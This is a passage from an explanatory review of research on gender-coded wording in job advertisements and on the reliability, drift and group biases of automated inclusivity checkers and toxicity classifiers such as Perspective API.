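Hu, Denier and colleagues find three mechanisms in these numbers. In the first, wording and workforce together reproduce segregation. Advertisements for jobs with more women are more family-friendly and talk more about an inclusive culture, and both attract still more women. Advertisements for male-dominated jobs use more of the feminine words that name a gender, which also reproduces segregation because these words seem to put women off. The second mechanism disrupts segregation, because advertisements for jobs with more women use more feminine personality and role words, and these lower the share of women. The third is the absence of an effect, as with policy statements and the share of women.

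Race is the clearest example of wording as a symptom. Each additional percentage point of minority workers raised both inclusion scores by about 0.8 points, but neither kind of language noticeably changed the share of minority workers. Hu, Denier and colleagues suggest that applicants may think the statements are only for show, or that shortlisting and interviews may cancel out their effect. Policy statements are ambiguous even as a symptom, because they were least common where around 11% of workers belonged to racial minorities and more common where the share was lower or higher, perhaps because some employers write them to make up for the diversity they lack.

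Taken at face value, the feedback loops are weak. One more point on the family scale raises the share of women by 0.313 percentage points, which in turn raises the score by less than 0.03 points. More strikingly, feminine personality words appear to reduce the share of women, although women preferred feminine wording in the 2011 experiments.

There are good reasons to doubt that negative sign. The method assumes that an advertisement's length changes the score, that length affects the workforce only through that score, and that nothing else influences both length and workforce. The second assumption looks doubtful because length can change all six scores. The model's estimate for personality words includes every effect of length on the workforce, including whatever parental leave and equality statements contribute in longer advertisements.

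This flaw could produce the whole pattern in the middle column of the table. Each estimate is roughly the relation between length and the share of women, divided by the relation between length and that particular score. The first relation is slightly positive (a correlation of 0.063) and the same for all six scales, so a score will seem to attract women if it rises with length and repel them if it falls. Hu, Denier and colleagues added about 60 masculine entries and just over 20 feminine ones to the older personality lists. Longer advertisements may well contain more of the masculine entries, and then feminine wording would appear to drive women away even if no woman had reacted to it.

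The p-values fit this explanation. They lie between 0.026 and 0.052 for all six scales, as expected from six versions of a single relation. Correcting for the number of tests raises them to between 0.060 and 0.070, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, though Hu, Denier and colleagues say this does not alter their conclusions. They also ran a standard test of their instruments, length and its square, and found no fault. But that test checks the two against each other, so it could miss a fault they share. Their tables omit the first-stage results, which would show how each score varies with length.

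The null result for race relies on length too, so it supports the critics less than it first appears to. The estimates in the opposite direction are more believable, though the nature of the work may explain part of what the model attributes to the women who do it. Care work employed mostly women in 2001, but it involves caring in any decade, so its advertisements would probably mention caring whoever did the job. Whether the wording follows from the work or from who does it, an editor can't change the cause.

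The family scale has the largest positive estimate, and its words mostly describe terms of employment, such as "part-time" and "paid leave". If these words attract women, it is most likely because the jobs suit them, and an employer who added the words without changing the job would be lying. Hu, Denier and colleagues suggest that employers use the findings to redesign jobs. The effect may also vary over time, since their estimate for the family scale was 0.27 points lower in 2021–2023 than in 2018–2020.

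### A symptom can also be a cause

People who favour rewriting reply that wording can be a symptom of the workplace and still have its own effect. Hu, Denier and colleagues similarly argue that a workforce can't change unless the process that selects people into it changes, and that the job advertisement is the first step in that process.

The best evidence for the reply among these studies comes from an experiment with invented job advertisements. Burn, Firoozi and colleagues posted advertisements for administrative assistants, shop staff and security guards on a real job board in US cities and recorded who applied. Each advertisement had three sentences stating requirements for communication, physical ability and technology. The researchers randomly varied whether these sentences were neutral or contained age stereotypes. Some of the stereotyped sentences were subtle, while others followed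 examples that AARP, an organisation for older Americans, had criticised, such as "You must be a fit and energetic person".

Applicants to the stereotyped advertisements were on average 2.7 years younger, and the share over 40 was 9.4 percentage points lower. The subtle sentences alone lowered that share by 7.9 points. The researchers found no sign that older applicants hid their age on their CVs in response to the stereotypes. Because the advertisements were not for a real workplace, the difference could not have come from a workplace's culture or existing staff.

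The phrases resembled the language that predicted discrimination in the earlier correspondence study. The same kind of wording can therefore both reveal an employer's attitude and discourage people from applying. Burn, Firoozi and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Age Discrimination and Age Stereotypes in Job Ads* that such wording has about as large an effect as direct discrimination in hiring. They had warned in the original paper that both estimates come from particular experimental conditions and may not hold for the whole labour market.

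It is uncertain how far this applies to masculine-coded and feminine-coded words. A 60-year-old who reads that applicants must be "digital natives" learns fairly clearly whom the employer wants, while a woman who reads "competitive" learns much less. Only experiments on gendered wording, such as those of Castilla and Rho (2023), can measure its effect.

More applicants don't guarantee more hires, either. If an employer dislikes older workers but rewords its advertisement to attract them, more of them will waste time applying. But Burn, Firoozi and colleagues point out that American discrimination cases usually compare the people a firm hired with the people who applied. An employer whose advertisement deters older workers has fewer of them to reject, which makes discrimination harder to show. Better wording would lead more of them to apply, and a pattern of rejecting them would be easier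 to prove.

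## The case for replacing the scores: they misjudge what is said

Some researchers think that the tools often score text inaccurately, so a writer who improves the score may spoil a sentence that had nothing wrong with it. An early version of Jigsaw's toxicity model gave a high score to "I am a gay man", and the easiest way to lower that score is to delete "gay". Supporters and critics of rewriting usually assume that the score is correct, and argue about whether changing the text changes anything else.

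These researchers doubt the scores' construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept in its name. Construct validity is hard to test in inclusivity checkers because nobody has a collection of advertisements whose effect on women is already known. But researchers can at least check whether tools with the same purpose produce the same results.

### Four checkers that rarely agree

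The four German checkers that Mihaljević and colleagues compared all draw on the same psychological research, including the 2011 word list. FührMINT, from the Technical University of Munich, is free and has a public list of 124 word stems. BetterAds and 100W are commercial products with unpublished lists. Stafff, a free web form from a start-up, went offline during the study.

FührMINT classified 72% of all 160,246 advertisements as feminine, while BetterAds and 100W classified about 80% as masculine. The comparison of all four tools covers the 86,132 advertisements that Stafff scored before it closed.

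| Tool | Feminine | Masculine | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| FührMINT | 73.7% | 16.9% | 9.5% |
| BetterAds | 11.7% | 82.3% | 6.0% |
| 100W | 16.2% | 81.6% | 2.2% |
| Stafff | 33.9% | 43.9% | 22.2% |

All four tools classified only 11.6% of these advertisements the same way. If each tool had classified them at random in the proportions above, all four would have matched on about 5%.

All four tools could have agreed on at most 31% of the advertisements, even if they had ranked them in the same order. BetterAds classified only 11.7% as feminine, so the four can't have agreed on "feminine" more often than that. Adding up the lowest figure in each column gives the 31% limit.

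The cut-offs are a large part of the problem. 100W scores texts from 0 to 1 and counts them as neutral only between 0.85 and 0.9, whereas BetterAds puts the neutral point at 0.5. 100W also treats an advertisement with no coded words as masculine, while the other three tools treat it as neutral. Mihaljević and colleagues recalculated every score with one formula, the difference between the two word counts divided by their sum, and counted only zero as neutral. Half of the advertisements that 100W had classified as masculine became feminine.

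The tools also disagree when nobody applies a cut-off. The researchers drew 1,000 random pairs of advertisements, ten times over, and checked which one in each pair scored as more feminine. All four tools picked the same one in about 26% of pairs, compared with the 12.5% expected if each tool had picked at random.

Some of this remaining disagreement comes from how the programs match words. FührMINT looks for its stems anywhere inside a word, and German builds long words out of short ones. The stem "führ", from the verb for "lead", also occurs in "Führerschein" (driving licence), one of the five masculine words FührMINT finds most often. "Pflegefachkraft" (nursing professional) counts as feminine for "pflege" (care) and as masculine for "kraft" (strength). FührMINT classified so many advertisements as feminine because it found an average of 7.4 feminine words per advertisement, compared with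 2.7 for 100W, while their masculine counts differed by only about one word.

The lists also conflict. FührMINT and 100W list "Teamfähigkeit", the ability to work in a team, as feminine, but BetterAds lists it as masculine. Stafff lists "Flexibility" as feminine, and BetterAds lists it as masculine. An employer who adds either word could improve the advertisement according to one checker and make it worse according to another. Only 40 terms were in the same category on all four lists.

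The tools do better on large groups of advertisements, where some of the errors cancel out. FührMINT, BetterAds and 100W all classified a larger share of advertisements as feminine in health and social care than in any other field, and all three classified more advertisements as masculine when the job involved leadership. A sociologist comparing occupations might reasonably use any of them, although their results differed for computing jobs, which BetterAds rated among the most masculine and FührMINT rated less masculine than average. An employer checking a single advertisement has much less reason to trust the result.

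### What a toxicity score measures

Many researchers relied on one tool, Jigsaw's Perspective API, to measure toxicity, so they rarely had conflicting scores. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool. Researchers used it to measure online discussion in 50 of them and to evaluate what language models write in 61. Studies that share a tool are easy to compare, but their agreement is not evidence that its scores are right.

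Jigsaw's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people out of a discussion. The instructions for the people who labelled the training comments required only one of the two, so they could mark a rude joke as toxic even if nobody would leave over it. The model therefore learned a broader concept than the one its users had read about. The link between rudeness and leaving is also doubtful, since people in one field experiment spent less time on social media when researchers removed toxic posts.

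The model also scores each text without its context. "I know where you live" gets the same score whether a friend writes it when offering a lift or a stranger writes it after an argument. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues add that the system read only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention.

The score is easy to misread because the chance that a comment with a given score is toxic depends on how common toxic comments are. Jigsaw normalised its scores on a set of comments of which half were toxic. Suppose that 80% of the comments scoring 0.8 in such a set are toxic. That score is then four times as common among toxic comments as among harmless ones. If the same ratio holds on a forum where one comment in 100 is toxic, the odds that a comment with this score is toxic are 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%. Researchers choose a cut-off, often without reporting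 why, and treat every comment above it as toxic.

Many of them have also used the score to measure something else. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) uses Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's public data, to measure how often American legislators post uncivil messages. The researchers reasoned that a model of rudeness should recognise political incivility. After checking some posts by hand, they set the cut-off at 0.82, which classified 0.8% of the Twitter posts as uncivil.

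Gervais, Dye and Chin tested that kind of reasoning in 2025 on congressional tweets that people had coded for incivility. They used F1, a common measure of how well a classifier finds what it is looking for. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged tweets that really are uncivil, with recall, the share of uncivil tweets that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

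F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. A perfect classifier scores 1. According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, Perspective's best F1 at any cut-off was 0.33. If precision and recall were both 0.33, then for every 100 uncivil tweets the tool would correctly flag 33, miss 67 and wrongly flag 67 civil ones. F1 also depends on how common incivility is. Flagging every tweet would give an F1 of 0.33 if a fifth of them were uncivil.

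*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) reported a similar result for television news. People rated a month of three American news programmes and found clear differences in civility between them, but Perspective could not reliably tell the programmes apart. It tended to treat mentions of group identity as incivility, and such mentions are constant in American political news.

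Some evidence supports the tool. Hopp, Vargo and colleagues (2020), in *Correlating Self-Report and Trace Data Measures of Incivility*, asked people how often they were uncivil in political discussions online and then scored their posts with Perspective. People who admitted to more incivility tended to write posts with worse scores. Two of the four authors, Dixon and Thain, had also worked on Jigsaw's study of bias in its model, but the finding is plausible. As with the job checkers, the scores can be informative about a person's posts as a whole and still be wrong about many of them.

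Researchers were still using the service to score political speech in its last year. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), for example, scored posts on X from the 2024 presidential election to compare how partisans write within their own circles and to their opponents. They at least set out to measure toxicity, the score's intended use.

### The same text with a new score

A word list from 2011 gives a text the same count today as it did then, but Perspective's scores changed over the years because Jigsaw kept retraining the model, often without telling users.

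*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its creators had scored the sentences by September 2020 and split each one into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers give the prompts to a language model and score what it writes next. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in February 2023, the number above the usual cut-off of 0.5 had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper describes this as a fall of 49%, though its counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts were no longer classed as toxic, and 232 were newly classed as toxic.

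The change also affected HELM, a public benchmark that ranked 37 language models on toxicity, among other things. HELM stored each model's results from the day of testing, so it was comparing scores from different versions of Perspective. Rescoring the stored texts changed the results of 13 models on the main toxicity measure, which altered 24 positions in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although neither the model nor its texts had changed. The least toxic models were hardly affected.

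This is a serious problem for research on making models less toxic. Researchers often copy the results of older methods from earlier papers and score only their own. Since the newer versions of Perspective mostly gave lower scores, a new method could look like an improvement just because its inventors tested it later. One method, UDDIA, had scored 33.2% in a paper from a few months earlier and scored 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues repeated the measurement. (The figure is the toxicity of the worst of 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts.)

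Jigsaw had reason to retrain its model. Slurs and coded language change, and Jigsaw was also trying to correct known biases, so some of the 10,000 prompts may never have deserved their old scores. But users had no version numbers to cite and could not go back to an earlier model. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all texts together and recording the date. For benchmarks like HELM, they suggest rescoring a fixed set of control texts whenever a new model is added. If the control scores change, the older results need updating.

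Nobody will be able to follow that advice after Perspective closes at the end of 2026, and Jigsaw is not offering direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use this archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but it has no scores for any others.

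### Errors that fall on particular groups

Toxicity models make more mistakes about some people's writing than about others', so their mistakes do more than add random noise. The writers they misjudge more often would have to give up ordinary ways of speaking to follow the score.

The "gay man" example comes from Jigsaw's own researchers. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the error to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About a tenth of all comments were toxic, so more than half of those containing "gay" must have been toxic. A model trained on such data can learn to associate the word with toxicity, and the data contain too few harmless uses to correct this.

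To remedy this, they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained "gay" and other overrepresented identity terms. They tested the model on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by completing phrases like "I am" and "I hate all" with terms for many different groups. AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, rose from 0.952 to 0.960. Adding random Wikipedia passages instead lowered it slightly. Performance on ordinary comments stayed almost the same. The improvement is real but limited, because the team chose the identity terms by hand and real comments are more varied than the test phrases.

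Dixon and colleagues also point out that the harm depends on what a website does with the score. If it deletes high-scoring comments, people who write about being gay lose theirs. If moderators instead read the high-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones, those people's comments may appear sooner than everyone else's.

Names can also affect scores. A toxicity model tested in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" a score of 0.69. A website with a cut-off of 0.7 would block only the first.

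Jigsaw's competitors have similar problems. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often relied on words like "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too much counterspeech (replies that oppose hate, often by quoting it) and too many slurs reclaimed by the groups they target. They also missed coded hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. As a result, someone who quotes an insult to condemn it can score worse than a bigot who avoids the obvious words.

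Dialect is another source of error. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) entered pairs of equivalent sentences into Perspective. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% for toxicity, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English and is not an insult, scored 95%. A program that rewrites text to lower its toxicity score would turn the second sentence into the first, removing the writer's dialect without removing any hostility.

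The researchers then examined two widely used collections of tweets that paid workers had labelled. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words and trained a classifier on each collection. The first classifier flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. The second wrongly flagged 26% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive. It also failed to flag 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that workers had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, but only 4.2% of such tweets in African American English.

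These error rates treat the workers' labels as correct. If the workers overrated the offensiveness of African American English, the true gap is wider. Sap and colleagues tested this with new workers and 1,351 tweets. When workers saw only the text, they answered 42.5% of the time that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect, and to 30.1% when workers were asked to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have held back to avoid seeming prejudiced. But the experiment shows that labels depend on what the labellers know about the speaker, and most training data leaves that information out.

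People would still disagree about what is toxic even if they knew more about the speaker. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to consider a random comment toxic. A single score reflects one standard, so it will serve some people badly even if the model applies that standard perfectly.

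### Reasons to keep the scores

Defenders of the old tools can accept most of these findings and ask what else is available. A word list is free to run and applies the same rules to every text. If the list is published, anyone can also see how it reached its result. The Munich researchers published their stems, so a user who gets a masculine point for a driving licence can find the cause and ignore it. Lists also don't change over time, and people can keep using them after the company that made them stops supporting them.

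Perspective was free, returned a score in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. Having people read everything instead is expensive, and reading abuse all day can damage their mental health. Jigsaw also published more about its model than most companies do, including the "gay man" error. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that this openness is one reason critics have found so many faults in Perspective, and that closed competitors may be no better.

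The best argument for Perspective is how it performed on ordinary social media posts. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) took random samples totalling 240,000 tweets from everything posted on Twitter on 21 September 2022. Three annotators labelled each tweet for hate speech. The study then compared classifiers by average precision. This measure sorts the tweets from the highest score to the lowest, calculates at each hateful tweet what share of the tweets so far are hateful, and averages these shares.

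| Language | Perspective | Best open-source hate speech model | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.1% | 9.0% | 4.6% |
| French | 37.7% | 16.0% | 7.3% |
| Spanish | 34.1% | 11.6% | 7.2% |
| German | 18.8% | 19.3% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 10.2% | 5.8% | 1.2% |

Perspective was clearly ahead in French and Spanish and almost level with the best open model in German. These results used its score for attacks on identity, which is close to hate speech but not the same. Only about 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, so sorting them at random would have produced an average precision of about 0.7%. The scores therefore contained a good deal of information.

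Public hate speech models were still far too inaccurate to use alone. In English, Perspective reached 95.1% on a standard set of test sentences and 58.9% on academic datasets, but only 10.1% on real tweets. Hate speech is rare in practice, and merely offensive tweets are much more common. About a third of the 50 tweets that the best classifier for each sample scored highest were offensive but not hateful. Others only reported hateful remarks, such as one asking who had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Tonneau and colleagues conclude that public models should not remove tweets automatically but can help to select them for human moderators, who would have a great deal to read.

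The defence is strongest when a mistake does little harm, as when a person glances at a list of highlighted words or reviews flagged comments. It is weaker when someone rewrites a text until its score improves, because nobody reviews the individual errors and the rewriting is most likely to change the words that the tool misreads.

### What could replace them

One proposal is to replace Perspective with a system that also receives the earlier messages in a conversation and information about who is speaking to whom. This should help it judge reclaimed slurs and counterspeech, which differ from attacks mainly in who uses the words and why. But it would require collecting more personal data, often about people who are already targets of abuse.

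Another option is to rely more on human labels and preserve the disagreement among readers. If six of ten readers find a comment toxic, the score could be 0.6. Users would then know what the number means and which cases people dispute. The labels would need regular updates as language changes, and research grants that last a few years are badly suited to funding that work.

Language models can grade text against a written standard. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to grade politicians' tweets on a written scale from 0 (civil) to 3. Under the instructions, criticism of policies or performance is civil as long as it contains no insults, contempt or similar attacks. The researchers published the full prompt and used a fixed version of the model, so others can see what they counted as uncivil and dispute it. They withheld each politician's name, party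 and country from the model, which may reduce political bias but also removes context that could change a tweet's meaning.

Motte used both methods in a study of tweets by members of Congress. The main measure was Perspective's score, and the second was a language model with a definition that excludes respectful criticism. This is a sensible precaution, because a result that appears with only one measure may reflect the measure more than it reflects Congress.

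The accuracy of such models is less clear. Rosenblatt, Piedras and Wilkins, in *Critical Perspectives*, compared Perspective with simple GPT-3 prompts on a new set of difficult examples and found that Perspective had serious weaknesses in several categories. But in the HateDay tests, Llama did worse than Perspective in every language. The GPT-3 and Llama models tested are small or old by current standards, so neither comparison shows how well today's best models would do, or whether they make good judges of other models' writing.

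A written policy also does not guarantee that results are repeatable. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two open models for moderation, accept a policy as part of the prompt, but whoever writes the prompt then decides what counts as toxic, and few people keep track of its versions. OpenAI's moderation service is free, like Perspective, and the company can likewise change the model behind it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues set out ten requirements for a successor:

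| Requirement | What the successor's makers should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give each version of the model and data a label that users can cite |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops being reliable |
| Context | Accept the speaker, target and earlier messages as input, or report that they are missing |
| Uncertainty | Base the score on how far people agree |
| Languages | Test each language separately and publish the results |
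| Independence | Keep the tool open-source, free of any vendor and separate from the systems it evaluates |
| Transparency | Let outsiders inspect the model, its training data and the labelling instructions |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with affected communities and record where they disagree |
| Accountability | Commission regular independent audits and publish both the faults and the repairs |
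| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that no single funder can end the service |

The language requirement addresses failures like one Ghosh and colleagues found in 2021, when Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97. Independence matters because some developers used Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to grade the finished model, so an error it made in filtering could also go unnoticed in grading.

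Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues say that no available classifier meets even the first two requirements together. They did not build a replacement or estimate its cost. But they point to Dynabench, a testing platform that Meta started and handed over to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022, as evidence that a company can give up such a tool without shutting it down.

Most of these requirements would improve an inclusivity checker too. A published list with version numbers and a stated purpose would have prevented some of the confusion in the German tools. But such a list would not show that an advertisement with a better score attracts more women. Mihaljević and colleagues know of no research showing that a feminine word cancels out a masculine one, and they suggest that developers could drop the scores and just highlight words. They also call for studies of what happens when employers use the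 tools. An employer could run such a study without a perfect measure of wording, by publishing two versions of an advertisement and counting who applies.

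## Does rewording job advertisements change who applies?

Several research teams have counted who responds to differently worded job advertisements, but few could show two versions of the same advertisement at the same time. They found that swapping coded words for neutral ones has at most a small effect. Naming women in the job title has sometimes had a larger effect, and cutting requirements attracted more men and more women. The studies vary widely in how well they can separate the effect of the wording from that of the job's other features.

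### Swapping coded words

The largest study of coded words found almost no link between a job posting's wording and the gender of the people who inquired about it. In *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, Castilla and Rho (2023) used two years of data from a North American recruiting platform, with 296,000 job postings and about 487,000 job seekers. They scored each posting by how stereotypically feminine its words were and checked who wrote to the recruiter to ask about the job. According to MIT Sloan's *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn’t help attract more women*, one standard deviation more feminine wording went with a 0.3% higher probability that a woman would inquire, compared with a man. If the wording caused this difference, rewriting a posting from very masculine to very feminine, say four standard deviations, would add about 1.2%.

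Employers chose this wording themselves, so the true effect may be even smaller if jobs that women already prefer have less masculine advertisements, or larger if employers soften their wording because they have trouble attracting women. The data also cover only people who had already opened a posting, so they leave out anyone who skipped it because of the title.

Castilla and Rho therefore ran an experiment too. They recruited 2,500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and offered them a link to a part-time job as a research project assistant. About 1,500 clicked on it. The researchers randomly showed each of them a feminine, masculine or neutral version of the posting, with words like "supportive" and "sensitive" in the feminine one and "assertive" and "outspoken" in the masculine one. They also varied the recruiter's name, using Jennifer, John or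 no name. Women were more interested in the job than men overall, but neither the wording nor the recruiter's name had a statistically significant effect on whether women applied.

This experiment could have missed a modest effect. About 500 people saw each of the three wordings. If half of them were women and half of those women applied, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 12 or 13 percentage points between the masculine and feminine versions, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Most women also wouldn't expect to be outnumbered in an assistant's job on a research project, so masculine wording was less likely to put them off. The platform data are better evidence that the average effect is small. Castilla and Rho call their result "unexpected" in MIT Sloan's *Gendered Language in Job Postings Has Little Effect on Applicant Behavior* and encourage employers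 to look for better solutions.

He and Kang (2025) provide the main evidence on the other side in *Debiasing job ads by replacing masculine language increases gender diversity*, which combines four studies. In a pilot, they showed 793 people examples of masculine language in advertisements and asked for their reactions. Many women and almost a third of the men said they would be less likely to apply. This is weak evidence about behaviour, because the question draws attention to words that readers in the 2011 experiments had not noticed.

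Next they examined 576 advertisements from a large Canadian company and the 32,834 people who applied. They scored how typically male each applicant's first name was, using the share of people with that name who have been men. Advertisements with more masculine language had applicants with more male-typical names, among both women and men. *Removing Words With Gender Bias in Job Ads*, a UCLA Anderson Review article about an earlier version of the research, reports that women made up 41% of applicants when an advertisement's wording was less masculine than average and 34% when it was more masculine. A gap like this would also appear if the company used more masculine words for the jobs that fewest women want.

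### One firm's live advertisement

Kang and He then persuaded a Canadian investment firm to change a real advertisement. The firm reposted the same entry-level job roughly every month, and most applicants were men. In January 2019 the researchers replaced masculine phrases in the advertisement, changing "passion for capital markets" to "interest in capital markets". In a 500-word advertisement, the edit would have cut the number of masculine words from about eight to three. Kang and He report that the share of feminine words rose slightly, from 0.61% to 0.89%, but that readers did not find the new version more feminine.

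Women's share of applicants rose by about four percentage points, and the increase lasted for the ten months that the researchers tracked it. That is a sizeable change for so little work, given that women made up 19.3% of the 3,503 applicants over the whole period. Cheryan and Muragishi point out that applications also increased from men with less typically masculine names, which suggests that the old wording had put off some men too.

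The weakness is that the study did not randomise which advertisement people saw. Everyone who applied before January 2019 saw the old one, and everyone after that saw the new one. If the firm also visited more universities that year, or if more women were finishing finance degrees, the result would look the same. The ten months from January to October leave out the end of the year, which matters if men and women tend to apply at different times. UCLA Anderson Review says that applications from both sexes rose after the edit. He and Kang have an explanation for the extra men, but better publicity for the firm would have had a similar effect. Chance alone would rarely produce a four-point difference among this many applicants, unless the share of women varies widely from month to month.

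Another problem is that the researchers had to infer applicants' gender from first names, because the firm doesn't ask for it. They could not classify 540 people, nearly as many as the 675 they classified as women. If the mix of unclassifiable names changed during 2019, perhaps because more people applied from abroad, the measured share of women could have changed without any change in who found the advertisement attractive.

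A further experiment with 790 people did use random assignment, but it measured ratings of the job instead of applications. It compared the old and new wording under a fictional company's name, and the analysis focused on people who had worked in male-dominated industries. Women who considered their gender important to who they are found the new version more appealing and said they were more likely to apply. Other women showed no difference. Among men, only those who identified weakly with their gender preferred the new version.

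These details may be unreliable. In the earlier version of the research, with nearly 700 participants, women preferred the new wording however strongly they identified with their gender. Dividing 790 people by gender, wording and strength of identification also leaves small groups, so the general preference for the new wording is more believable than the details about who has it.

The edit may also have changed more than the tone. The firm's human resources staff confirmed that the content was the same, but a student who is curious about finance can honestly claim an interest in capital markets and might hesitate to claim a passion for them. Some of the new applicants may have applied because the requirement sounded lower.

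The two teams' results are compatible. A four-point increase in a finance job that mostly men apply for would be too small for Castilla and Rho's experiment to detect, and it could disappear in an average over 296,000 postings of all kinds. But employers have only one live example of a rewrite having a large effect, and it had no control group.

### Naming women in the job title

Most German job titles are grammatically masculine. "Entwickler" can mean a developer of either sex or a male developer, while "Entwicklerin" means a female developer. Many employers now write "Entwickler:in", a gender-fair form that covers both sexes. Unlike replacing "competitive", this change explicitly mentions women.

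Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026), in *The Gender of Opportunity*, tested the colon on the job platform Workwise. Between September 2021 and November 2022, they randomly gave 894 advertisements a gender-fair title and left 1,004 with a masculine one, changing nothing else in the text. The titles appeared in copies of the advertisements that Workwise places on other websites, where job seekers see them in search results and email alerts before opening the advertisement. Applicants have to register with Workwise, so the researchers did not need to guess their gender.

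The researchers had predicted that gender-fair titles would bring in more applications from women. Women's applications did not increase significantly across all 1,898 advertisements, but the results differed among the three fields in the experiment.

| Field | Women among employees | Advertisements | Estimated change in women's applications per advertisement | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT and development | 16.3% | 648 | −0.1 | 0.88 |
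| Business and management | 43.9% | 701 | +2.4 | just under 0.05 |
| Marketing and sales | 54.0% | 549 | −0.9 | 0.41 |

Gorny and colleagues describe the change in business as an increase of nearly 50%, because business advertisements with masculine titles received an average of 4.9 applications from women. They found no drop in applications from men in any field, although the 178 people with hiring experience whom they surveyed expected, on average, that gender-fair titles would attract women and put off men.

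The 50% figure is very uncertain, as the 95% confidence interval around the 2.4 extra applications runs from almost zero to 4.7, or from about 1% to 97%. It is probably also somewhat too high, because Gorny and colleagues used a Tobit model, which treats an advertisement with no applications as if its true demand could be below zero. The 2.4 estimates the effect on this hypothetical demand. The effect on real applications is smaller, roughly 2.4 multiplied by the share of advertisements that received any. Across the experiment, about 71% of advertisements had at least one application from a woman. If the share in business was similar, the gain was about 1.7 applications, or 35%.

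It is also unclear whether business really differs from the other fields. The researchers planned to estimate the effect separately for each field but did not predict which one would respond, and with three fields there is a fair chance that one will produce a p-value near 0.05 by luck. Before they adjusted for differences between companies and advertisements, women's applications rose by 2.1 in business and fell by 2.1 in marketing, with neither change quite reaching significance. If the business result is taken seriously, the marketing result deserves attention too. Still, random assignment makes this better evidence about cause than the investment firm's before-and-after comparison, and it is encouraging for employers who want to use these titles that there was no clear loss of men.

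The same forms appear to have a larger effect in data without random assignment. Hetjens and Hartmann (2024), in *Effects of gender sensitive language in job listings*, analysed 256,934 listings on the German platform StepStone, which registered users viewed 47.9 million times. About 89% of the listings had a masculine title plus a note such as "(m/w/d)", for male, female or diverse. Women's share of views was generally higher when the title contained the feminine ending.

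Hetjens and Hartmann estimate, using a statistical model, that a construction job with a masculine title and such a note gets 37% of its views from women. The share is 42% when the title includes the feminine ending after a colon, asterisk or underscore. It is only 39% with an asterisk but no ending, as in "Lehrer*" for a teacher, although the asterisk is the best-known symbol of gender-sensitive German. They conclude that the visible feminine form probably matters most.

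But employers chose these titles, and they may choose differently for different jobs. An employer looking for a secretary might use only the feminine form because it expects a woman to apply. To reduce this problem, Hetjens and Hartmann looked at nursing jobs alone and found a similar pattern, with the neutral "Pflegekraft" attracting the smallest share of women. However, hospitals that write "-in" may also differ from other hospitals in pay or working hours, and the study's tiny p-values don't rule out such differences. The p-values were also calculated as if the 47.9 million views were independent, but one person can open dozens of listings.

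The Workwise experiment gives a rough check on how much of the StepStone pattern comes from the titles themselves. A rise in women's share of views from 37% to 42% means about 23% more views by women for the same number of views by men. Workwise advertisements received around 30 clicks from women on average, so a similar effect there would add about seven. Gorny and colleagues found no overall change in women's clicks, and the upper end of their confidence interval is about five extra clicks. The platforms and jobs differ, but a good part of the StepStone difference probably comes from which employers use which titles.

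### Changing what the advertisement asks for

The largest differences appear when employers explicitly ask for a man or a woman. Chaturvedi, Mahajan and Siddique (2025), in *Gendered language in job ads and applicant behavior*, studied 157,888 advertisements on an Indian job portal, which drew 6.45 million applications. About 8% of the advertisements made such a request. Their working paper, *Words Matter* (2022), compares advertisements for the same occupation in the same state. Women's share of applicants was 15.5 percentage points higher when the employer asked for a woman and nearly 10 points lower when it asked for a man. The average share was about 32%.

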